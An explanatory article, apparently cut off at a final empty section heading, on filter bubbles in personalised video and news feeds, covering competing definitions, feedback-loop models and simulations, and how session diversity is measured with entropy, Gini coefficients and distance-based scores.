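# Filter bubbles in personalised feeds: how narrow a day's feed is, how broad months of it are, and how each is measured

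## What is a filter bubble, and over what period?

A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees online, caused by software that picks items for that person individually. The American entrepreneur and activist Eli Pariser popularised the term in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. He was thinking mostly of search engines, but writers have since applied the term to news sites, social networks and short-video feeds on apps like TikTok.

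Researchers still disagree about whether filter bubbles exist. Some of the disagreement concerns facts about algorithms and people, but much of it comes from differences in what researchers count as narrow, whether they count the items offered or the items watched, and how long a period of viewing they examine. A feed that looks narrow over one day can look broad over six months.

### How a feed picks its items

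The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* distinguishes three ways of filling a feed. A subscription feed shows posts from accounts the user follows. A network feed also shows posts that those accounts reshare. An algorithmic feed shows posts the platform expects the user to engage with, whoever made them. Most platforms mix these. X, for example, combines posts from followed accounts with posts that machine learning finds elsewhere on the platform, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). TikTok's "For You" feed is close to purely algorithmic.

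TikTok describes its procedure for choosing videos in five steps. The system retrieves a large number of candidate videos that have passed moderation. For each candidate, it estimates how likely the user is to like, share, finish or skip it, and combines the estimates into one score. It then sorts the candidates by score. If some of the top videos are too similar, for example because they use the same sound, the system replaces them. Other rules apply along the way, such as one that reserves room for creators from the user's region. The estimates draw on the user's past behaviour and other people's. If a stranger engaged with two videos that the user also engaged with, the system rates the user as more likely to engage with a third video from the stranger's history.

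Platforms predict engagement rather than long-term satisfaction because they can observe how users react to each post, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Companies want advertising revenue and returning users, but nobody can trace those goals back to the choice of a single post, so engagement serves as a proxy. Platforms weigh it differently. Facebook averages likes, reactions, comments and reshares, while YouTube ranks by expected watch time. YouTube dropped click-through rates in 2012 because ranking by them had filled the site with clickbait thumbnails.

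Watch time matters most on short-video apps because, as *Beyond a Scalar* (2026) points out, the app logs it for nearly every video it shows, whether or not the viewer presses anything. It also carries more information than a click, since it distinguishes brief skips, real viewing and sustained attention, according to *DADF* (2026), a paper on correcting errors in watch-time prediction. Those errors also shape the feed, because videos that the model overrates get too much exposure, and videos that people would have watched to the end may never appear. TikTok starts by inferring what new users like, while other networks start by asking whom they want to follow. This gives TikTok users less explicit control, according to *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, by Kaplan, Patel and colleagues.

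Feeds adapt to users over more than one timescale. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a deployed system that reorders upcoming videos on the phone itself in response to scrolling and likes. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* lists a person's record over the past 14 days among the signals for predicting whether they will watch a video for over 30 seconds. A feed that adapts to moods within minutes and to habits over weeks could plausibly narrow over one of these periods or both.

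### What Pariser was worried about

Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, retells the anecdote that opens Pariser's book. In spring 2010, while the Deepwater Horizon rig was spilling oil into the Gulf of Mexico, Pariser asked two similar friends, both educated, left-leaning women in the American Northeast, to search for "BP". One got news, while the other got investment information and nothing about the spill on her first page except an advertisement from BP. Pariser attributed the difference to personalisation and concluded that each of us was coming to live in a separate universe of information.

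Nicholas Negroponte had already described a newspaper personalised for a single reader, the "Daily Me", in 1995, and he welcomed the prospect. Pariser added a feedback loop. A click signals an interest, the service responds with more of the same, and the extra exposure strengthens the interest, which leads to more clicks. Dahlgren (2021), in *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure*, compares this to a microphone too close to its loudspeaker.

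Pariser's book covers several worries under the name "filter bubble", and in 2026 Albert, Leysen and colleagues distinguished some of them in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*. Pariser feared that personalisation leaves "less room for the chance encounters that bring insight and learning". He also feared "autopropaganda", in which people's own ideas come back to them and harden, and he thought that stories about sex, power and gossip would get into the bubble most easily. Evidence for one of these worries isn't automatically evidence for the others. A feed that shows a birdwatcher only birds removes chance encounters without affecting her political beliefs, and a feed full of gossip may still cover hundreds of people and places she has never heard of.

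### Neighbouring ideas

People also narrow what they see through selective exposure, the tendency to seek out information that supports what they already believe. *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes personalisation that users select for themselves from personalisation that an algorithm selects in advance; only the latter makes a filter bubble. Selective exposure is real but moderate. Dahlgren cites a meta-analysis in which people preferred supporting over challenging information by 0.36 standard deviations, and by 0.46 for political information. Evidence that people actively avoid challenging information is much weaker, so there is less reason to expect the loop to shut out all dissent.

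The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "echo chamber" in 2001. Bruns complains that neither Sunstein nor Pariser defined their terms clearly, and he offers minimal definitions of echo chambers and filter bubbles. On his account, an echo chamber forms when people preferentially connect with each other, by friending or following, and leave outsiders out. A filter bubble forms when they preferentially communicate with each other, by comments or mentions. His definition of a filter bubble doesn't involve an algorithm, so a study could find no such bubbles and still leave open how TikTok's ranking affects a viewer who follows nobody and comments on nothing.

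Homogenisation means that users become more like one another. It sounds like the opposite of a filter bubble, and earlier work treated the two as a trade-off. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) simulated users who each drifted towards increasingly similar items even without recommendations. Recommendations broadened what each user consumed and made users more alike.

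Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, argue that the trade-off comes partly from how people measured it. In their simulation, genres lie along a line and each user has a favourite point on it. Items vary in genre and quality, and each round every user picks a new one, guided by noisy impressions and a recommendation. They define the filter bubble effect as how far apart users' average genres lie, divided by how widely each user ranges across genres, and they also track the two quantities separately. Recommendations based on past consumption weakened the effect, but almost entirely by drawing everyone towards the same blockbusters, and the range of a typical user hardly changed. The two simulations therefore disagree about whether recommendations broaden an individual's diet, and simulations alone can't settle the question for real users.

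The choice of measure can determine whether a study finds a filter bubble. Suppose that everyone on a platform watches the same ten football clips. A study would find a severe bubble if it measured individual narrowness, but none if it used Anwar and colleagues' ratio, because the users don't differ from each other. Under the definition at the top of this section, these feeds are narrow but aren't filter bubbles, because the selection isn't personalised.

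### Three places to look

Albert and colleagues examined what empirical researchers had measured when they reported on filter bubbles. Their search found 626 distinct papers, of which 116 passed screening. They coded 40, in four rounds of ten, and stopped when further papers yielded no new concepts. They identified three recurring types.

Some studies look for the bubble in exposure, meaning the items the system shows, whether or not the user watches them. Albert and colleagues call this the algorithmic exposure bubble. Their example is an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, that compared the topics and political leanings of recommendations on two news websites with different recommender systems. Other studies look at consumption, meaning what users click, watch or come back to. This is the user-behaviour-narrowing bubble, and the simulation by Anwar and colleagues is an example.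 In the preference-reinforcement bubble, what the user wants narrows or hardens. This type comes closest to Pariser's fear of autopropaganda. It is also close to selective exposure and echo chambers, but its supposed cause is the recommender system rather than the users themselves.

Measuring exposure, consumption or preferences can lead to opposite conclusions about the same feed. Suppose an app offers a woman a hundred videos on 25 topics, and she skips everything except the videos about baking bread. Her exposure is broad and her consumption is very narrow. Her preferences may not have changed at all, because she is baking this weekend and will have lost interest by the next. Three researchers, one using the platform's logs of what it showed her, one using her watch times and one using a questionnaire, would each correctly report a different finding.

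Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour is especially doubtful. Dahlgren points out that an algorithm can record a choice, which is an action, but not a preference, which is a state of mind. Someone may pick a film about journalism for its actors, and an atheist may visit a religious website to collect counterarguments. An algorithm or a researcher taking such choices at face value will predict the wrong tastes.

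Albert and colleagues also sorted the papers by whether information passes between user and system once or repeatedly. They list sixteen of the forty under a single exchange: one search query, for instance, and one page of results. Such a study can show that two people get different results. It can't show that anyone's results are narrowing, because narrowing takes at least two points in time. (The sample wasn't designed to be representative, so the proportion says little about the whole field.)

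### Is the concept too vague to test?

Several critics think the term "filter bubble" is poorly defined. Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* compares five definitions that don't describe the same thing. Bruns argues that every empirical team has therefore had to supply its own definition, so a study that finds bubbles may not contradict one that finds none.

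Dahlgren separates a technological claim, that a user's choices narrow what the algorithm offers next, from a societal claim, that personalisation cuts citizens off from opposing views and polarises them. The technological claim is well supported, though he finds it a bit trivial, while the societal claim is interesting but speculative. He says defenders of the thesis can advance the societal claim and fall back on the technological one when challenged. Pariser also predicted many harms, including less curiosity, less creativity and more confirmation bias, but never said how many would have to come true to confirm the thesis.

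This criticism seems right about the 2011 book, but it applies less to *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (Michiels, Leysen and colleagues, 2022), which aims for a testable definition. It defines a technological filter bubble as a fall over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations, in any dimension, that results from the choices of the parties who shape those recommendations. This definition makes no claim about democracy. It requires diversity to fall, so a feed that was narrow on the first day and stays equally narrow doesn't qualify. The fall also has to come from the recommender's side, so a test needs to rule out that the user lost interest in everything else. *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) adopts the definition and adds that such bubbles aren't necessarily harmful in themselves.

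The definition's weakness is the phrase "in any dimension". Researchers can classify videos by topic, creator, language, mood, length, political leaning and in many other ways. In almost any feed, diversity in at least one of these dimensions will fall by chance over a given month, so a researcher who checks enough of them will find a bubble. The definition becomes testable once researchers choose the dimension in advance.

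The difference between topic and viewpoint causes the most confusion. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes filter bubbles as a narrowing in the breadth of viewpoints, which is what most of the political debate is about. A feed could cover cookery, football, housing and immigration but show only one party's views whenever politics came up. Another could cover nothing but one election and include every candidate's views. If we counted topics, the election feed would look like a bubble and the one-party feed wouldn't, and counting viewpoints would reverse that. For much of what people watch on a video app, such as bread-making or guitar lessons, it isn't obvious what a range of viewpoints would be.

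### A narrow day in a broad half-year

The definition by Michiels and colleagues doesn't specify a period, so "over time" could mean an hour or a year. An item is one video, post or article. A session is one unbroken sitting with a feed, and a day may include several. A keen user has perhaps a hundred sessions in a month, which is long enough to take up a hobby and drop it. The window is the period a researcher chooses for a calculation.

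Whether someone appears to be in a filter bubble can depend on the period measured. A few topics may take up most of a person's viewing on a typical day, while the same person's viewing over half a year spreads across a great many. Researchers have reported this pattern in the histories of TikTok users.

Three imaginary viewers use a video feed for six months. Ana watches cooking, football and guitar videos every day. Ben also watches three topics a day, but his keep changing, and by the end of June he has watched sixty. Cleo watches a little of all sixty every day. Ben looks as narrow as Ana when measured over a day, but as broad as Cleo when measured over the six months. Both measurements are correct, but neither is enough to tell whether Ben is in a filter bubble. His days are narrow, but they were just as narrow in January, so his daily range hasn't shrunk. The totals also don't show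 whether each change of topic came from Ben, the feed or that week's news.

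## Why would a feed narrow, and what widens it again?

A feed can narrow even if nobody designed it to, because the system learns a viewer's tastes from their viewing history, which its earlier selections shaped. The feed shows some videos, the viewer watches some and skips others, and the platform retrains its model on the new records. The retrained model then picks the next videos, and the cycle repeats. A topic that appears often has more chances to collect viewing time, so it can look better liked in the records than a topic that rarely appears.

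### Two topics, ten rounds

Suppose a feed carries only football and guitar videos, half of each. The viewer likes both. She watches 60% of the football videos and 50% of the guitar videos. After each round, each topic gets a share of the next feed equal to its share of the videos she watched. If the first round has 100 videos, she watches 30 about football and 25 about guitars, so football gets 30/55 of the second round, or about 55%. The next round starts from there. If football has a share *f* and guitar a share *g*, then

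new *f* / new *g* = 0.6*f* / 0.5*g* = 1.2 × *f*/*g*

The ratio between the topics grows by a factor of 1.2 every round. After ten rounds it is about 6.2, and football fills 86% of the feed.

The viewer's tastes haven't changed. She would still watch half the guitar videos she was shown. The feed narrows because the system counts the videos she watched without allowing for how many it showed her. If it divided the number watched by the number shown, it would get rates of 0.6 for football and 0.5 for guitar every time, and it could hold football at 55% of the feed indefinitely. But even a system that had the exact rates would fill the feed with football at once if it always showed the topic with the higher rate.

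Engineers distinguish exploitation, showing items the model already predicts the user will like, from exploration, showing items to learn what the user likes. Suppose a fifth of our feed goes to exploration, split evenly between the two topics. Guitar videos then always make up at least 10% of the feed. Football creeps towards 90% if the system doesn't learn from the exploratory videos, but levels off at about 66% if it does, because the extra guitar videos keep producing evidence that she likes guitar.

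| Round | Football's share, no exploration | A fifth explores, system ignores the results | A fifth explores, system learns from the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 71% | 67% | 62% |
| 10 | 86% | 79% | 65% |
| 20 | 97% | 88% | 66% |

Boredom can also widen a feed. In the version without exploration, suppose the viewer tires of football after ten rounds and watches only 40% of it, while still watching 50% of guitar. The ratio of football to guitar then shrinks by a factor of 0.8 each round, and after eight rounds the feed is about half and half again. Guitar then fills most of the feed until she tires of that too, by which time football may interest her again. With sixty topics instead of two, such a feed could be narrow on almost any day and broad over six months, like Ben's.

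This rotation needs a delay between seeing a lot of a topic and tiring of it. If her interest fell as soon as football took up more of the feed and recovered as soon as it took up less, the feed would settle on a steady mix instead. The rotation also needs a way for a topic to return after it has almost disappeared, which is one reason exploration and boredom work better together than either does alone.

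New uploads help widen a feed because they have no viewing record, so the platform has to show them to people to find out who likes them. Some of those people will be outside the usual audience. Trends can widen feeds on a larger scale, as when engagement from millions of people during a World Cup pushes football into the feeds of viewers who never watch it. Neither is a complete remedy. A thousand new football videos a day will refresh a football feed without adding a topic, and a trend that widens each person's feed also makes people's feeds more alike.

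### What if watching changes the viewer?

The viewer in the example has fixed tastes. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) also let tastes change. They represent a user's interest in an item at time *t* by a number, μ_t, which is positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. Typically, μ_t rises when she clicks on a recommended item and falls when she ignores it. They call an interest degenerate if it can move arbitrarily far from its starting value.

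In their simplest version, interest follows the rule

μ_(t+1) = (1 + *k*)μ_t + *b*

where *k* describes how interest feeds on itself and *b* is a constant push. Take *b* = 0 and a starting interest of 1. If *k* is 0.1, interest reaches 2.6 after ten showings and goes on growing exponentially. If *k* is −0.1, interest falls to 0.35 and heads towards zero. More generally, for any *k* between −2 and 0, interest settles at −*b*/*k* however often the system shows the item. So a great deal depends on the sign of *k*, and the paper offers no measurement of it.

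Jiang and colleagues also proved two theorems for interests that move partly at random. Under the first, an interest will eventually exceed any bound if it always has some chance of rising when it is high and some chance of falling when it is low. This condition is very mild, but the conclusion is weak, because it allows an interest to stay near its starting point for years and only very occasionally move far away. The second theorem gives the result people worry about, in which an interest moves to an extreme and never returns. It requires a much stronger assumption, that a high interest tends to rise further and a low one to fall further. Boredom has the opposite effect, so the theorem doesn't apply to people who get bored.

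Jiang and colleagues simulated a user choosing from 100 items, five at a time, for 5,000 steps. Under every system except random selection, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five items that reinforced themselves most. An "oracle" that knew the user's interests exactly pushed them to extremes faster than two standard methods that learned by trial and error. Random selection also pushed interests to extremes, but much more slowly. In this model, the recommender affects how fast interests become extreme, but whether they do depends on the user.

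Adding a little random noise to the oracle's ranking, a form of exploration, made interests degenerate faster, because the oracle then happened to show items that engaged the user more strongly than the ones it had been recommending. Adding more noise than that slowed the degeneration.

Their best remedies were continuous random exploration and a growing stock of items. If the stock is fixed, a platform must repeat at least one item endlessly. If it grows at least in proportion to time, the platform can cap how many times it shows each item. In the simulations, this stopped the drift under random selection and both trial-and-error methods, but not under the oracles. However, the theory treats "items" and "categories of items" interchangeably, and platforms gain new categories much more slowly than new videos. The remedy therefore seems better suited to preventing endless repeats of one video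 than endless videos about football.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) objected to two of these simplifications in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*. The theorems assume that the system shows each item infinitely often, and that a reaction to one item gives no information about similar ones, although most recommenders rely on that information. Kalimeris and colleagues instead used matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. It scores each pair of user and item by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. When a user likes one football video, their scores for similar videos also rise. A score of zero means a predicted 50% chance that the user likes the item.

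Their central assumption is that users' existing preferences grow stronger. If an item's score is positive, the user's true chance of liking it is slightly higher than the system predicts, and if the score is negative, it is slightly lower. This gap is smaller for items the user already feels strongly about. Each retraining moves the prediction towards the user's true preference, but by then that preference has grown slightly stronger. They proved that, if the items are varied enough, the process has only one balance point, where every score is zero, and that users who start anywhere else move away from it.

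They then simulated the process with 100,000 artificial items and with real film and song ratings. The predicted chance that a user would like an item moved towards 0 or 1, and recommendations concentrated on the items that had matched the user best at the start. This happened faster when the system favoured top-scoring items more strongly. More impressionable users also drifted faster. The process slowed when the system updated its picture of the user more cautiously.

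Again, the result follows almost directly from the assumption. If the user is always slightly more extreme than the estimate, the estimate will keep moving outwards. A user who tires of things could instead be less extreme than the estimate.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations, with two groups of about 37,000 users each. Videos with borderline nudity had averaged over a quarter of what these users saw in a week. For one group, the researchers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Over three weeks, that group saw fewer of them, and its overall interaction with content, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%. So the ranking had been showing these users more of the videos than was good even for engagement. The experiment didn't measure whether their taste for the videos had grown, which is what the theory is about.

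In 2023, Jinghua Piao and colleagues used video and news records to track whether real users' viewing narrows over a long period, which neither paper above did. They used the term "information cocoon" for a state in which people see only a few topics or viewpoints. They measured variety by entropy, which is high when someone's viewing is spread evenly over many topics. After a year, more than 57% of active users had lower entropy than before, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team reaches milestone in complex socio-technical system*.

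That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because about half of users would show a fall if everyone's entropy varied at random. In such a large dataset, 57% suggests a real tendency towards narrowing, but over 40% of users showed no fall, and the figure doesn't measure how large the falls were. A before-and-after comparison also doesn't separate the algorithm's influence from people settling into their habits.

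In *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?*, Piao and colleagues at Tsinghua University use a model to explain the pattern. In the model, positive feedback and matching people with items similar to what they have seen narrow a feed, while negative feedback, such as a thumbs down, and random exploration counteract that narrowing. The model has three states (diversification, partial cocoons and deep cocoons) and predicts critical transitions between them, meaning that a small change in these forces can tip a system from one state into another. A gradual increase in personalisation might therefore have little effect for a while before suddenly having a large one. This prediction doesn't establish whether real platforms are near such a tipping point.

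All these models need a rule for how people react to what they see, and some recent simulations use a language model for this. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, simulated about 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys, and retrained the recommender after each of 15 rounds. The variety of categories on offer fell in most cases, though less under "generative" recommenders, which compose a code for the next item piece by piece instead of scoring every item. Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SimTok*, simulated 20 viewers of short videos. Variety dropped sharply in the first rounds, then partly recovered among viewers whose instructions gave them motives such as entertainment or escapism, but stayed low among viewers defined by personality scores. Whether the feed recovered therefore depended on how the users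 were described, which is a good reason not to read either outcome as a forecast. The simulated shoppers also had to pick one of five products every round, and couldn't search or leave. The simulated viewers read titles and category labels and never saw a video. *SimTok* also defines anyone who sees fewer categories than the median user as being in a bubble, so some people could be classed as in bubbles even if everybody's range were growing. Such simulations can be used to compare recommenders under identical conditions, but not to measure how quickly real people get hooked or bored.

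### Variety within a user and between users

A feedback loop can affect how varied each person's consumption is, how much people differ from one another, or both. Anwar and colleagues measure each as a variance along their line of genres. Variety within users is the variance of the genres each user consumes, averaged over all users. Variety between users is the variance of users' average genres.

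Suppose one user watches videos at positions 1 and 3, and another watches videos at 7 and 9. Their averages are 2 and 8, so the variance between users is 9, while the variance within each user's viewing is 1. The paper's filter bubble effect is the first variance divided by the second, which is 9 here. If a recommender then sends both users to positions 4 and 6, the ratio falls to 0, although neither user watches a wider range of videos than before.

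Recommendations based on past consumption had a similar effect on the 1,000 simulated users over 100 rounds. Their average range was nearly unchanged, but users with mainstream tastes ranged less widely than they did without recommendations, while users with unusual tastes ranged more widely because the system pulled them towards popular items far from their own favourites. An average over all users can therefore stay flat while many individual feeds narrow.

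When the simulated users learned each item's true genre, they stuck more closely to what they liked, but when they learned its true quality, they looked more widely for good items. Anwar and colleagues also tried a recommender that promotes the most popular items within each genre, so that small genres don't have to compete with large ones. This increased the variety of what each user consumed. The simulated users have fixed tastes, though, so the simulation leaves out the drift in tastes that worried Jiang and Kalimeris.

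### More variety at the end, less variety over time?

Some studies find that recommendations broaden what individuals consume, and others find that they narrow it. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, propose that the result depends on whether researchers compare end points or follow users through time. Their simulation is more realistic than most because it starts from records of what people bought on Amazon and listened to on Last.fm, a music service. After filtering, the Amazon data had 1,021 users and 1,448 items, which seem to be product categories such as coffee. The Last.fm data had 366 users and 9,254 artists.

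The researchers trained and tested the recommenders on the first six months of real data. They then ran the simulation for 24 monthly rounds, retraining the recommenders after each. Every simulated user made as many choices on each day as the corresponding real person had. An adoption rate set how often those choices came from a list of 20 recommendations. The researchers tried rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so the simulated users ranged from ignoring the list to choosing only from it. They tested eight recommenders and ran each configuration five times.

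Barlacchi and colleagues measured individual variety by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a user consumes all of her items equally often and approaches 1 when a few items make up nearly all of her consumption. At the end of the 24 rounds, higher adoption rates generally went with lower coefficients, which they read as more individual variety. The effect was strong on Last.fm under all eight recommenders. On Amazon it was mild, and under some recommenders the coefficient rose slightly at moderate adoption rates before falling at higher ones.

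Collective consumption on Amazon mostly became more concentrated. Under one recommender, SpectralCF, the coefficient for all users together rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. When the adoption rate rose from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of coffee increased by 36%, while purchases of other items in the comparison fell by up to 86%. Changes on Last.fm were much smaller.

Over the months of the same runs, however, individual variety fell. The average individual coefficient rose steadily at every adoption rate and in both datasets. Higher adoption lowered its starting level but hardly changed its later rise. The paper concludes that the gain in individual variety is "illusory" and that the feedback loop reduces variety over time.

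However, the decline also appears at an adoption rate of 0, where nobody ever follows a recommendation, so recommendations can't have caused it there. The other runs follow similar paths, so they give little reason to think that recommendations caused the decline in those runs either.

One possible cause is the rule that simulated users follow when they choose items on their own. It draws 40% of the options from the user's past favourites, 40% from items popular with everyone, and only 20% from items the user has never tried. It also gives popularity more weight for users whose past consumption is more uneven. Simulated users' past choices therefore feed back into their later ones even without a recommender.

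The measure may be another cause. The paper's formula uses a user's whole consumption history, and the simulation keeps adding new choices to a single dataset. Each monthly value therefore probably covers everything up to that month, though the paper doesn't say so outright. If so, the coefficient can rise even if the user's behaviour hasn't changed.

A hypothetical listener plays two artists once each every month, an old favourite and one who is always new to her. Her plays within any month are perfectly even, so the coefficient for that month is 0. After *n* months, however, she has played the favourite *n* times and *n* other artists once each, and the coefficient for her whole history is (*n* − 1) / 2(*n* + 1). It rises from 0 in the first month to 0.42 after a year and 0.46 after two. By this measure she has lost a great deal of variety, but she has kept the same habits and discovered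 24 new artists. The effect would be weaker in the actual simulation if, as the published procedure indicates, the counts include the initial six months. Her coefficient would then rise from 0.36 to 0.47, still steadily but flattening out with time, much like the Last.fm curves.

The apparent gain from recommendations has a similar weakness, because the coefficient measures how evenly a user consumes items but not how many different items they consume. Someone who buys only coffee and batteries, equally often, gets a perfect score of 0. A user who picks fairly evenly from a short list of recommendations could also score well despite trying few different items. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge this for SpectralCF on Last.fm, where they attribute the lower coefficient to users spreading their listening differently among artists they already played. Calculating the coefficient separately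 for each month, and reporting it with the number of different items consumed that month, would show how much of the gain and the decline is real.

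## How is the variety of a single session measured?

Suppose an app sorts its videos into 30 topics and shows a viewer 20 videos in one session. She swipes past most of the football videos within seconds but watches a lot of the cooking ones.

| Topic | Videos shown | Share of videos | Seconds watched | Share of watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 8 | 40% | 80 | 16% |
| Cooking | 5 | 25% | 300 | 60% |
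| Guitar | 3 | 15% | 60 | 12% |
| Comedy | 2 | 10% | 30 | 6% |
| Dogs | 1 | 5% | 20 | 4% |
| News | 1 | 5% | 10 | 2% |

### Counting the topics

Category coverage is the number of topics that appear divided by the number available, here 6/30, or 20%. It gives the single news report as much weight as all eight football videos. The top-N share is the fraction of the session taken up by the N largest topics, here 40% for football alone and 80% for the top three. Both shares would be the same whether the remaining four videos covered two topics or four.

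Shannon entropy uses every topic's share. If *p*_i is the share of topic *i*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*_i ln *p*_i

Entropy is zero when every video is about the same topic and highest when all topics are equally common. Here it is 1.53. Because entropy is hard to picture, researchers often convert it into the effective number of topics, *e*^*H*, which is the number of equally common topics that would give the same entropy. Here that number is 4.6.

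van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, splits diversity into the number of types, how evenly items fall among them, and how different the types are. The effective number combines the number of types with their evenness, so quite different sessions can get the same score. As *Testing the Impact of Semantics and Structure on Recommendation Accuracy and Diversity* (2020) points out, an even three-way split has an effective number of 3, and a 60/20/10/10 split has one of 2.97. Yet the biggest topic fills a third of one and well over half of the other.

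Normalised entropy divides *H* by its maximum, to give a number between 0 and 1. The maximum can be defined in several ways. Dividing by ln 30, for the 30 topics on the app, gives 0.45. Dividing by ln 6, for the 6 topics that appeared, gives 0.85. Dividing by ln 20 gives 0.51, and is also reasonable because 20 videos can't cover more than 20 topics if each video has one label.

The Gini coefficient has a similar problem. If *x*_i is the number of videos on topic *i*, *n* is the number of topics and *x̄* is the average number of videos per topic, then

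*G* = Σ_i Σ_j |*x*_i − *x*_j| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

Barlacchi and colleagues include only the items a user consumed. For the six topics here, that gives 0.40, which is moderately uneven. Including the 24 topics that never appeared gives 0.88, which seems extreme. In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) include empty categories when they measure how users of two discussion sites spread their comments across communities. They also correct for the limit on how evenly a few items can spread over many categories. With 20 videos and 30 topics, the lowest possible coefficient is 0.33, and rescaling so that 0.33 becomes zero changes 0.88 to 0.82.

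The Gini coefficient and the effective number of topics can give different impressions of the same people and both be correct. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a *Washington Post* experiment in which readers using ordinary search had an average Gini coefficient of 0.953 and an average effective number of topics of 4.58. The coefficient suggests that these people read about a single subject, while 4.58 topics suggests fairly ordinary newspaper readers. The coefficient is so high mostly because there are many topics that any one reader hardly touches.

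Now compare the session with another, which has five videos each on football, cooking, guitar and comedy.

| Measure | First session (8, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1) | Other session (5, 5, 5, 5) | More varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category coverage | 20% | 13% | First |
| Effective number, from entropy | 4.6 | 4.0 | First |
| Effective number, from squared shares | 3.8 | 4.0 | Other |
| Top-1 share | 40% | 25% | Other |
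| Gini coefficient, topics seen | 0.40 | 0 | Other |

The squared-shares version comes from *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026), an audit of a news app. This version divides 1 by the sum of the squared shares, which is known as the HHI. Squaring gives large topics more influence, so the eight football videos count more heavily against the first session. Two papers could therefore both report an "effective number" but rank the two sessions differently.

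### How different are the topics?

All of these figures would stay the same if we replaced the guitar videos with handball videos, although the session would then be mostly sport. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) gives a musical example. One listener splits her time equally between two Beatles songs, and another between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. Measured by entropy or the Gini coefficient, the two listeners' choices are equally diverse.

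Measuring the distance between items fixes this. Researchers often use an embedding, which represents each item as a list of numbers so that similar items lie close together. They can then average the distance over all pairs of items in the session:

average distance = (sum of *d*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

A related measure, Rao-Stirling diversity, works with topics instead of items. It multiplies the distance between each pair of topics by both topics' shares and adds up the results.

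Average distance is very popular, but Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, show that it can reward near-duplicates. If videos are placed on a line from 0 to 1, with ten nearly identical clips at each end, the average distance between the 20 is 0.53. If the 20 are evenly spaced along the line, it is only 0.37. The measure therefore rates a session of essentially two clips, each shown ten times, as more varied than a session of 20 different ones. The minimum distance between any two videos ranks these sessions correctly, but a single repeated clip would make it zero however varied the other videos were. Ohsaka and Togashi conclude that average distance isn't suitable for measuring diversity, and that minimum distance, though often useful for improving a list, isn't necessarily suitable either.

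van Dam has a different objection, which applies to any measure built from pairs. Suppose three videos have three tags each, and each pair of videos has one tag in common. If all three share the same tag, the session has seven different tags. If each pair shares a different one, it has six. The distances between pairs are identical in both cases, so no average of them can detect the difference.

For music, Anderson and colleagues use the generalist-specialist score. They train an embedding on more than 850 million playlists, so that songs that people put in the same playlists end up close together. They then find the average position **μ** of everything a listener played, and measure how closely each song points in the same direction:

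GS = Σ *w*_j cos(**s**_j, **μ**) / Σ *w*_j

Here **s**_j is the position of song *j* and *w*_j is the number of times the listener played it. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, so a listener with a high score is a specialist. Two equally played songs at right angles score 0.71, while two very similar songs score close to 1. On Spotify the score correlated at −0.77 with the entropy of a listener's genres, so entropy, the simpler measure, would often have ranked people in much the same way.

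This score can also rate a listener with two narrow habits as broader than one whose songs are spread evenly between them. Lower scores mean broader listening, and twenty songs in two tight groups at right angles score 0.71, while twenty spread evenly between those two directions score 0.89.

### Shown or watched?

All the calculations so far used the videos shown. Weighting topics by watch time lowers the effective number of topics from 4.6 to 3.4, and cooking replaces football as the largest topic, with 60%. A researcher with only the watch times might conclude that the feed was promoting cooking, when football was the topic it showed most, even though the user didn't want it.

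Real records rarely match either definition exactly. Park's exposure data list the articles the app recommended on a given day, some of which may never have appeared on the reader's screen. His consumption data are clicks, which don't show whether the reader got past the headline.

The choice mattered a great deal in the *Washington Post* experiment. Lee and colleagues gave some readers an AI-written answer, citing up to five articles, above the usual search results. Among those who opened articles, the effective number of topics was 3.81 for the articles alone and 5.48 with the answers included. Readers with AI answers covered more topics than the control group when the answers were counted, but individual concentration didn't differ significantly when only opened articles were counted. The researchers count an answer as consumed once it appears on the page, but some readers will have scrolled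 past it, so part of the consumption they measure is only exposure.

Even a perfect record of what a user was shown wouldn't explain why a session was narrow. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, make this criticism of entropy, coverage and top-1 share. In one of their simulations, diversity fell more slowly with more adventurous users than with the original users and a different recommender.

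### Who sorted the videos?

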